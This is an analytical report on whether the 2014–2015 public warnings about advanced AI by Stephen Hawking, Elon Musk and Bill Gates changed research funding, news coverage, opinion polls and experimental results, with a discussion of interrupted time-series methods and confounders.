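# The effect of the 2014–2015 AI warnings by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates

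## What was said in 2014 and 2015, and what would count as an effect

Between May 2014 and January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates each warned publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. None of them was an AI researcher. They worried that people could lose control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly all intellectual work. The idea was old, and the mathematician Irving Good had written in 1965 about machines that could improve their own design. But people this famous had seldom raised it, and newspapers around the world repeated their remarks.

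Over the next two years, AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, gained money, institutions and the signatures of leading scientists. It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused, because many other things happened in the same nine months. Much of that activity was the work of people who already knew Hawking or Musk, and some of it would probably have happened even if both men had said nothing. Any estimate of the warnings' effect has to start with the dates of these events.

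### The warnings of 2014

Hawking wrote the first warning with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their starting point was *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI that was then in cinemas. They wrote in *Stephen Hawking*, published in The Independent, that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The headline named only Hawking, the most famous of the four. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of the British press, dates the article to 1 May 2014, but a slightly different version was circulating in April, when the blogger Wei quoted a passage in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

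The four wrote that little serious research on these risks went on outside four non-profit institutes: the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Tegmark was only then founding FLI, with four others including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while FLI's *Our history* dates it to May. FLI launched publicly on 24 May, about three weeks after the article, with Wilczek on the panel (Tegmark 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). On 6 May, five days after the article, Moss (2014) mentioned on the Cambridge philosophy faculty's website that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on CSER's advisory board. The earliest of the warnings therefore came from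 people with ties to two of the institutes it recommended.

Musk's warnings were more casual. In June he told the broadcaster CNBC that he had put money into an AI company partly to keep an eye on the field, because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there". In early August he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, to his Twitter followers and added that people needed to be "super careful" with AI, which was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor, in *Elon Musk*, reported that readers had shared or marked the tweet thousands of times. Bostrom's book was a month old, and according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), American readers could not buy it until 1 September. The tweet therefore reached many people before the book could, which will make it hard to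 separate their effects in any record of public interest that autumn. There is one small sign that the tweet drew attention to the institutes, because on 5 August CSER noted in *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) that reporters covering Musk's remark had named it and the Future of Humanity Institute as two of the few centres on the subject.

Musk made his most quoted remarks on 24 October 2014, at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. When an audience member asked him about AI, he guessed that it was "our biggest existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." Live Science, in *Elon Musk* (2014), also reports that he leaned towards "some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international. He was so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the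 next questioner to repeat herself. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, thought he had spoken with unusual force.

Hawking spoke again on 2 December, this time alone, in an interview with the BBC. He said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He expected such a system to redesign itself at an ever faster rate while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, fell behind. The warning was part of his answer to a question about an upgrade to his speech software, which contained a simple form of AI. Like Musk's remarks at MIT, it was not part of a campaign. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, the software developer Rollo Carpenter took a different view and expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time".

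The warnings came while AI was visibly improving. Within a few years, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had made computers much better at recognising speech and images, and technology companies were spending heavily on it. Hawking and his co-authors pointed to self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana, and expected far greater achievements to follow. Genethique reported that Musk told a *Vanity Fair* conference in early October that nobody realised how far and how fast the field had come.

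### January 2015

FLI held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. AI researchers attended alongside economists, lawyers, philosophers and people who worked on long-term risk; nearly eighty of them appear in the group photograph. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of eleven, most of them AI researchers. The committee included Russell, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The programme gave as much room to jobs and law as to superintelligence. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat another participant's remarks without permission. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, reported that Tallinn funded the conference. Musk spoke in the session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. Neither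 Hawking nor Gates appears in the programme or the photograph.

The 2015 open letter followed within a week. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon reported over 1,000 signatories, and *AI Magazine*, which printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), reported nearly 7,000 by press time. Hawking and Musk signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning.

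The text they signed, which FLI keeps under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is much milder than the warnings and doesn't mention extinction, demons or superintelligence. It recommends research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they do what people want, and cites technical progress in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and similar tasks as the reason to act now. It cites as a precedent a panel on long-term AI futures that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, convened in 2008–09 and Horvitz co-chaired.

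The letter and Hawking's article share some wording. Both base the case for AI's benefits on the thought that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence", and both follow it with a nearly identical clause about not being able to predict what that intelligence could do when magnified by AI. Tegmark was an author of the article and the contact person for the letter. The sentence was evidently reused, which suggests that the same people worked on both texts, but this is not evidence that the article persuaded anyone to sign the letter.

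On 15 January 2015 Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him giving the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. By his own account, then, the researchers influenced him. But a donor's statement in an announcement is hardly a full account of his motives, since he had been worried since at least June 2014 and CSER already listed him as an advisor.

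Gates was the last of the three to comment. On 28 January, two weeks after the gift, a user of the website Reddit asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he replied. He expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, which would be good if managed well, and expected the danger to come a few decades later. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. A week earlier he had told an interviewer that his views were closer to those of Musk and Bill Joy than to Google's. Joy, a computer scientist, had proposed in 2000 giving up some lines of research altogether, but Gates did not want to stop or slow anything himself. Journalists were by then grouping the three men together, as in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*.

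The conference, the letter and the gift all came before Gates's answer, so it cannot have helped to bring them about. Any effect it had would be in what people did from February 2015 onwards.

### Statement, signature, money

In this report, "the warnings" means only the statements celebrities made about AI. Accounts of this period tend not to separate those statements from the open letters celebrities signed alongside researchers, or from a donation one of them made.

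| | Public statements | 2015 open letter | Money by the end of January 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking | May and December 2014 | Signed | None reported |
| Musk | June, August and October 2014 | Signed | $10 million to FLI |
| Gates | January 2015 | Not among FLI's listed prominent signatories | None reported |

A public statement reaches anyone who follows the news, requires little of the speaker, and rests only on the speaker's authority. Hawking and Musk had general authority, Hawking as a great physicist and Musk as the head of a car company and a rocket company. An AI researcher had no particular reason to defer to either.

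A computer scientist who saw the open letter would have found the signatures of the AAAI's president and the researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook, and may not have cared whether Hawking had signed. A newspaper editor would have cared a great deal. The headline of The Independent's report, *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research*, named only the two celebrities, though hundreds of scientists and technologists had signed. Hawking and Musk may well have brought the letter its publicity, while the researchers gave it its standing in the field.

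Signing the letter also required very little agreement with the warnings. Horvitz sat on the conference's organising committee and signed the letter. But *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat*, a BBC article from the same month, presents Gates as contradicting Horvitz, who had said that he "fundamentally" did not expect people to lose control of AI. Counting every signatory as a convert to Hawking's view would therefore include Horvitz.

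A donation can fund research without any publicity. A computer scientist can apply for a grant without knowing or caring about the donor's warnings about AI. FLI opened applications on 22 January (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*). Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, told reporters that the donation would "jump-start research on AI safety" (Hartford Business Journal), but this is not evidence about the effect of the tweets. Tallinn, who was much less famous than Musk, had already co-founded two of the institutes and paid for the conference. The grants could have been the same if an equally rich but unknown donor had given the same $10 million.

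### FLI's account of the year

In December 2015 FLI published its own account of what had happened, *The AI Wars* (Conn 2015). Conn wrote that few AI researchers had been worried about safety at the start of the year, "but that all changed quickly". She listed the growing popularity of Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference, two open letters (the January letter and a later one on autonomous weapons), Musk's donation, and many articles quoting Musk, Hawking, Gates and others. She also listed $15 million for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the launch that month of OpenAI, a non-profit research company with $1 billion behind it.

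This claim needs testing, and it comes from an interested party. FLI had run the conference, organised the letter and handled Musk's money, so it had good reason to see 2015 as a turning point. Conn's list also mixes possible causes of a change in researchers' views, such as the book and the articles, with possible results of that change, such as the new centre. Musk's gift could be either a cause or a result.

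The baseline, that few AI researchers were worried when 2015 began, is also doubtful. A committee made up largely of AI researchers had a four-day conference ready to start on 2 January, and dozens of their colleagues had signed a letter by 11 January. "Few" may still be right as a share of the whole field. If so, the people who acted in January had become worried in 2014 or earlier, and the change that Conn describes must have happened among the others.

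Her reporting from that month's Neural Information Processing Systems conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning, gives a more mixed picture of those others. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about travel to the star system Alpha Centauri. He was glad other people studied the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it. LeCun, who had signed the January letter, saw no reason why anyone would build a drive for self-preservation into a machine. Conn conceded that many researchers still were not worried, but she thought most now accepted that somebody should think about safety sooner rather than later. This claim is smaller and more believable than her opening one, but it does not show whether Hawking, Musk and Gates contributed to this change.

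### Counterfactuals and confounders

The effect of the warnings is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had Hawking, Musk and Gates not made their statements, everything else being the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers published 20 papers on AI safety in 2014 and 60 in 2016, and that without the warnings they would have published 50 in 2016. The effect of the warnings is then 10 papers, and the other 30 papers of growth would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe the counterfactual figure of 50, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison, for instance with people who did not hear the warnings, with the trend before May 2014, or with another episode in which a famous person gave a warning under different circumstances.

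Holding everything else the same means leaving the other people and motives in place. Hawking's three co-authors on the May 2014 article, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, could have published the same text without him, perhaps somewhere with fewer readers, so his contribution is the difference between the article with his name and the article without it. If Musk had not posted his tweet or made his remarks at MIT, he would still have been rich and privately worried about AI, and he might still have gone to Puerto Rico and given the money. His gift counts as an effect of the warnings only to the extent that speaking in public, or seeing the response, made him more likely to give.

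A change in timing can also be an effect. If the warnings led funders to make some grants a year earlier than they otherwise would have, a count taken in 2016 would show a large effect and a count taken in 2020 might show none, though both counts would be correct.

A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two move together without one causing the other. There are at least three candidates here. Progress in deep learning could have alarmed Musk and, separately, persuaded professors that safety had become a practical question. An explainer that Pressenza carried after the Puerto Rico conference accounted for the sudden headlines by saying that AI had reached milestones that experts five years earlier had thought were decades off. Bostrom's book could also have contributed to both the warnings and the research, since it prompted Musk's tweet and researchers could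 read it for themselves. The third candidate is the circle around CSER and FLI, whose members wrote the May article with Hawking and later organised the conference and the letter. Each of these would produce warnings first and activity afterwards, even if the warnings had not influenced any researcher or funder.

Some of the conference's influence may itself have been an effect of the warnings rather than a rival explanation for what followed. If some people accepted the invitation because Musk had made the subject hard to ignore, then excluding the conference's influence would understate the effect of the warnings. Only evidence about why particular people came, signed or paid can settle this.

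### Five hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that the warnings directly persuaded researchers and funders to change what they worked on or paid for. If that happened often, some of those people should say so, preferably in documents from the time, and their changes should date from after May 2014. One mild reason for doubt is that research grew, though only one of the warnings quoted above, the article in The Independent, called for it. Musk at MIT leaned towards regulation, and Hawking on the BBC and Gates on Reddit made no request.

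The warnings may have worked indirectly instead, by making the subject respectable. A researcher could have taken long-term risk seriously for years but kept quiet because colleagues regarded it as science fiction. Nerlich recalls that when CSER opened in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. Once a famous physicist had said much the same thing in public, speaking up became less risky for a researcher's reputation. If this hypothesis is right, we would expect little change in what researchers privately believed and a larger change in what they were willing to sign, supervise or fund. It is unclear whose endorsement mattered most. Hinton's signature probably reassured a professor of machine learning more than Hawking's interview did. If so, the effect came mostly from the letter, and the warnings contributed only as far as they helped to get it signed.

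Another possibility is that the warnings increased news coverage of dangerous AI and changed nothing else. If so, coverage would have jumped after each statement, with no matching change in grants, papers or researchers' opinions. Heavy coverage alone proves little either way, because we would expect it under every hypothesis here except perhaps the next one.

The next hypothesis is that an earlier network and technical progress produced both the warnings and the later activity. Much of the chronology fits. The Future of Humanity Institute dates from 2005, the AAAI's panel from 2008–09 and CSER from 2012, all before any of the warnings, and FLI was taking shape as the first of them appeared. The two causes would leave different traces, though. If the network was the main cause, new money and new institutes should cluster around people who already knew Tallinn, Tegmark or Bostrom. If technical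 progress was the main cause, researchers with no such ties should have taken up the subject at about the same time, and interest should follow the dates of technical results more closely than the dates of interviews.

Finally, the warnings may have backfired. AI researchers who heard outsiders talk of demons and the end of the human race may have concluded that the whole subject was a media scare and avoided colleagues who worked on it. Conn opened her article by complaining about "media fear mongering", and the panellists she heard in December all rejected the idea, common in press stories, that superhuman AI would arrive as a single event. The warnings may also have encouraged AI development, since comparing a technology with nuclear weapons draws attention to its power, and some people who believed Musk may have decided to build it. Evidence of a backfire would be researchers citing the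 celebrities as their reason for dismissing safety work, or money going into making AI more capable because of what the warnings implied about it.

More than one of these can be true at once, since what moved newspaper readers need not have moved professors or foundations.

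## What news archives and opinion polls show about public attention

News coverage is the most likely place to find an effect, because journalists reported all of the warnings, and it is also fairly easy to count. But coverage of AI was already growing before May 2014, so the warnings affected it only if it then grew faster or took on a more worried tone than it otherwise would have.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

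The longest count is in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017). Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher who co-chaired the AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures. He and Fast collected every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

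Three paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then read each paragraph independently. They rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, both on five-point scales, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One concern was loss of control over powerful AI systems, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films. The list had separate entries for AI that lacks ethics and for a "singularity" that harms humanity, so workers could have put coverage of the warnings under any of the three.

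The workers agreed more on whether a paragraph was about AI (97%) than on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic (70%). To decide how many of the three workers had to mark a paragraph before a hope or concern counted, Fast and Horvitz checked every paragraph that at least one worker had marked as expressing concern about military uses of AI. Of these, 81% did express it. Requiring two votes removed all the false cases but also 41% of the genuine ones, and requiring three removed 82% of the genuine ones.

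The researchers counted a concern if at least one of the three workers marked it, because many of the concerns were rare. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years. If the error rate for military uses also holds for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions are mistakes. The rule also misses any paragraph that all three workers overlooked, and the test could not detect those omissions.

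The share of Times articles that discussed AI fell after 1987, when the AI industry went into a slump, reached its lowest point in 1995, and began to rise sharply in late 2009. Optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones over the thirty years, and both became more numerous after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control grew to more than three times its 1980s level. Worries about jobs and hopes for healthcare and education also grew.

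Fast and Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism in news coverage of AI throughout the period they studied, although certain specific fears grew. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), which reports a survey of eight countries, describes this finding correctly and cites a second analysis that also failed to find AI coverage negative. Later writers have sometimes presented the record as newspapers turning against AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a move from largely optimistic to more critical coverage, especially after technical breakthroughs and "high-profile public debates". The warnings would be an obvious candidate for the cause if such a shift had occurred.

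Newspaper articles are only a rough guide to what the public thinks, so Fast and Horvitz repeated part of their analysis on Reddit. They trained a simple classifier on the labelled Times paragraphs to recognise talk of losing control of AI, and ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". Its precision was 80% in a sample of 100 posts they checked by hand. The trend on Reddit resembled the trend in the Times. This is some evidence that the fear had spread beyond one newspaper's staff, but Reddit users often share and discuss news stories, so the two trends are hardly independent.

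### What the rise says about the warnings

The rise in coverage began more than four years before Hawking's article in The Independent, so the warnings cannot have started it. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but note that the rise followed the revival of neural networks for language and perception and a front-page story about the AAAI panel's meeting at Asilomar in California. Horvitz co-chaired the panel, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance, but the timing is consistent with its having had an effect.

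The Times had also reported fears of losing control of AI before the warnings. Fast and Horvitz cite a 2009 article about computer scientists who, "impressed and alarmed" by progress in AI, were debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control. In 2014, the Times covered a new long-term study of AI's effects and reported scientists' worries about displaced workers, robotic warfare and surveillance. Those worries would have added to that year's pessimistic coverage even if Hawking and Musk had said nothing.

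The warnings could still have made an existing rise steeper, and the Times did cover them. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article on the problems that lead "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry". Because an article reporting a warning counts as an article about dangerous AI, some increase is automatic and shows only that the Times reported what famous people said. An increase in articles about AI risk that did not mention any of the three men would be more interesting, but Fast and Horvitz did not count those separately.

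They also did not compare AI articles with articles on other subjects. A newspaper's coverage of AI can become more negative simply because its coverage in general does. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, found that newspaper coverage of AI from 2022 to 2024 was much more negative in North America than in China, India or the Middle East. But North American newspapers were also more negative about other subjects. In the study's model, a North American article had a 33% chance of being negative if it was about AI and a 41% chance if it was about something else.

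### Interrupted time series

Researchers usually estimate an event's effect on figures collected over time with an interrupted time series. They calculate the trend before the event, extend it past the event to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and compare that estimate with what actually happened. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) explains the method for health interventions that began at a clearly defined time.

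The regression formula is:

Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − t₀)·Dₜ + eₜ

Here Yₜ is the figure for period t, for example the number of AI articles per 10,000, and t₀ is the period in which the event happened. Dₜ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The remaining letters are what the researcher wants to estimate, apart from eₜ, which is random variation:

- a is the level at the start of the series
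- b is the existing trend, the amount by which Y grows each period
- c is the jump at the event
- d is the change of trend, the extra growth in each period afterwards

Before the event Dₜ is 0, so the formula includes only the starting level and the old trend. From the event onwards it adds c immediately and another d for every period that passes. If the warnings produced a lasting step up in coverage, c would be positive and d about zero. If they made editors gradually more interested in AI, d would be positive. The formula would need another term to describe a burst of stories that died away. Some versions multiply Dₜ by t instead of t − t₀, and in those c is not the size of the jump, which has led to misreadings.

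Suppose a newspaper's AI coverage went as follows. The figures are invented.

| Year | AI articles per 10,000 | Straight line fitted to 2010–2013 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2011 | 12 | 12.5 | −0.5 |
| 2012 | 15 | 15.5 | −0.5 |
| 2013 | 19 | 18.5 | 0.5 |
| 2014 | 24 | 21.5 | 2.5 |
| 2015 | 30 | 24.5 | 5.5 |

Coverage grew by 2 articles from 2010 to 2011, then by 3, 4, 5 and 6 in the following years, a smooth acceleration with no break in 2014. If t₀ is 2014, however, the regression gives a jump of 2.5 articles and a doubling of yearly growth from 3 to 6, which looks like a strong effect of the warnings. It gives this result because it assumes that the trend from 2010 to 2013 was a straight line, rising by 3 articles a year, and four yearly figures are too few to show that it was not.

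More figures from after the event would not correct a wrong assumption about the earlier trend, but they would give the researcher something to check. With only 2014 and 2015, the researcher cannot tell a new trend from ordinary variation, because a line through two points always fits them perfectly. With 2015 alone, the gap of 5.5 could be a jump of 5.5 with no change of trend, no jump and a steeper trend, or any other values of c and d that add up to 5.5.

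In the New York Times series, the figure for 2014 combines the months before and after Hawking's article, and most of the warnings came in the second half of that year. The data stop in May 2016, so 2015 is the only complete year afterwards. Fast and Horvitz also describe coverage as having "exploded" since 2009, so its growth may already have been accelerating.

Monthly figures would help a good deal, and the articles carry exact dates, so someone could redo the analysis by month for AI coverage as a whole. Counting from January 2010, there would be 52 months before the first warning and 25 from then on. Mentions of loss of control are too few for this. Even if half of the 231 mentions fell after 2009, they would average about one and a half a month, and a single long feature could look like a surge.

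Monthly figures would also not separate the effect of the warnings from that of Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter, which all came between the warnings. The method works best with one event on one date, but the warnings were spread over nine months, and *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) describes other prominent people making similar statements until at least 2018. The best remedy would be a comparison series, such as articles about the commercial uses of machine learning. Technical progress should raise both series, while the warnings should mainly raise the one about danger.

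### Searches, parliaments and tweets

Some more detailed series exist, but they measure different things. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), part of AI Index's yearly collection of statistics on AI, includes monthly figures for Google searches in the United States from 2004 to 2019. Google gives these figures relative to the busiest point, which it sets at 100, rather than as numbers of searches. Searches for "machine learning" and "deep learning" began rising sharply in 2013, a year before the first warning. AI Index connects the rise in machine learning to advances such as the results of the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs try to recognise the objects in photographs.

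People who search for "machine learning" mostly want to learn it or use it, so these figures are weak evidence about fear. They show that interest in the technology was rising for reasons unrelated to Hawking or Musk. Progress in deep learning is therefore a serious confounder for any count of AI stories in 2014 and 2015.

AI Index also counted mentions of AI and machine learning in the US Congress and in the British and Canadian parliaments, and there were few before 2016. Nothing in these records resembles a prompt response to the warnings, though a delayed effect is possible because politicians can take years to pick up a subject. The same report's daily figures for world news in 65 languages would suit an interrupted time series, but they begin in January 2017.

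Twitter activity matches the timing of the warnings most closely. Existential risk became a popular theme in tweets about AI after the fourth quarter of 2014, when Musk made his "demon" remark and Hawking gave his BBC interview. This was probably not a coincidence. But people repeating or mocking the two men's words on Twitter would have produced the same pattern, so it is stronger evidence that the warnings spread than that they changed anyone's mind. In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) attributed the "buzzing" in the media to the combination of Musk's and Hawking's comments and Bostrom's book.

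More recent research on AI in the news has not filled the gap, because most of it starts too late. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, but only from 2018 onwards, and it cites Fast and Horvitz for earlier decades. The articles Piper and Pearman studied begin in 2022. *Media's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* does cover 2014 and 2015, and found a balanced portrayal of AI in three American newspapers. However, it uses only 166 articles for ten years and begins just four months before Hawking's article.

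### Opinion polls

Several pollsters asked people about AI and human survival soon after the warnings. The first poll was in December 2014, when YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* reported Americans' reactions to Hawking's prediction from a few weeks earlier. Half thought that AI probably would not lead to the end of humanity, and 27% thought that it probably would.

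The Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, about two months after Gates's comment. In February 2016 the television programme *60 Minutes* and the magazine *Vanity Fair* polled 1,021 American adults, also by telephone. CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) gives the results. In Britain, YouGov ran a survey for the British Science Association. Fast and Horvitz date it to 2015, but Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) and Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported it as news in March 2016. YouGov has also repeated a separate question in Britain since 2016, which appears in its *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023).

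| Poll | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, December 2014 | Whether AI could lead to the end of humanity, as Hawking predicted | 27% "probably would" |
| Monmouth University Polling Institute, US, spring 2015 | How worried people were that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| CBS News, US, February 2016 | Whether human or artificial intelligence is the greater threat to humanity | 30% artificial |
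| British Science Association, UK, reported March 2016 | Whether the development of AI "poses a threat to the long term survival of humanity" | 36% yes |
| YouGov, Britain, 2016 | Up to three most likely causes of human extinction | 5% chose robots or AI |

These answers run from 5% to 44%, and most of the difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. Many people will say they are somewhat worried about a danger when a pollster names it, but far fewer will pick it from a list of dangers. The figures of 27% in December 2014 and 44% the following spring are therefore not evidence that fear of AI rose. The pattern by age also changes with the wording. Young Americans were the most inclined to accept Hawking's prediction (38% of under-30s, against 17% of over-65s), but in the Monmouth poll people over 55 were somewhat more worried than people under 35.

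The *60 Minutes* poll also asked what people thought of the quest to advance AI, and 53% called it important, about 20% unnecessary and 15% dangerous, while 4% thought it would make God angry. Another question asked where people would hide from a robot army, and 3% chose Stephen Hawking's house from the list of options. The pollsters evidently expected people to connect Hawking with AI by then. Because the poll was taken only once, it doesn't show how many of the 15% would have said "dangerous" two years earlier.

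None of the survival questions in the table has results from before May 2014, so they can't be used to compare opinion before and after the warnings. However, Monmouth repeated a more general question that another pollster, Cambridge Reports, had asked in 1987 about whether computers with AI would do society more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts of both.

| | 1987 | 2015 |
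|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% |
| About equal | 29% | 43% |
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% |

The increase in "more harm" is within the 2015 poll's margin of error of about 3 points. The fall in "more good" is too large for that explanation, but the two polls are 28 years apart and don't show whether it happened in the last few months of that period. The largest shift was towards "about equal", whereas a public frightened by Musk's warning would probably have shifted towards "more harm".

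Monmouth also asked how much people had heard about recent developments in AI. Despite months of headlines, only 12% had heard a lot, and 35% had heard nothing. Of those who had heard a lot, 44% were very or somewhat worried about human survival, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. If the news had frightened people, those who had heard a lot should have been clearly more worried than the rest.

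This comparison is the closest the polls come to testing the warnings, and it is weak evidence against a large effect on the public. About 120 people in the sample had heard a lot about AI developments, so the margin of error for that group is roughly 9 points. They were also more likely to be college graduates, who worried much less than others, so the news may have made them more worried than before without making them more worried than everyone else. The question was also about AI developments in general, and someone who had read a lot about self-driving cars might never have come across Hawking's interview. Measuring how a warning affects the people who hear it requires an experiment in which researchers choose who hears it.

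## What experiments and natural experiments on prominent voices show

No researcher controlled who heard Hawking's and Musk's warnings in 2014. Since then, several teams have shown people messages about the dangers of AI in experiments, and medical researchers have studied what patients did after a celebrity spoke about a disease. The AI experiments mostly measure opinions a few minutes after the message. The medical studies track behavior over weeks or months, but the researchers did not randomly assign patients to hear the celebrity, so they had to estimate what patients would have done if the celebrity had not spoken.

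### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from February, May and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the May experiment. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in content. They assigned people to groups at random, so any difference between the groups' later answers must come from the headlines or from chance.

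The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in February and by 0.25 in June, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether such headlines distract people from present harms like bias and misinformation, so they also asked about those harms.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on | Scale | First experiment to measure it | June experiment |
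|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, the usual 5% threshold would still produce three or four apparent effects by chance, so they also ran a stricter test that corrected for this. Only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 below them pass the stricter test. Even the main effect is a bit fragile, because when the June participants rated existential harm on a 1–10 scale instead, the increase was 0.31 points and did not pass the stricter test.

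So reading that AI might destroy humanity probably makes ordinary people think it somewhat more capable of doing so, at least for a few minutes. The effect in 2014 could have been larger, since the idea was new to more people, or smaller, since nobody had yet used ChatGPT. The participants were also shown the headlines, whereas many people in the Monmouth poll had heard no recent news of AI. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to the kind of change that matters here, but their article reports only the results on beliefs.

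### Whether the speaker matters

Those experiments varied what people read, not who was warning them. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity, has tested clips and articles featuring Hawking and Musk. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes its first study, in which 500 American and Dutch participants each saw one of ten items. These included a CNN clip about Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, a CNBC article about a similar remark of his, and a video of Musk. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before seeing the item to 20.3% afterwards.

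There was no control group. Everyone answered the same question twice in one sitting, before and after an alarming article or video, and could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. That alone may explain some of the increase.

The CNN clip did especially well, and Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Otto's summary, suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason. Jakub Kraus disagreed because the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking and its results were unremarkable, while most of the CNN clip was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, whom Kraus thought an excellent speaker. Kraus's objection is sound. The study had 50 people per item, and every item differed in length, format and argument, so the result can't be attributed to Hawking's name.

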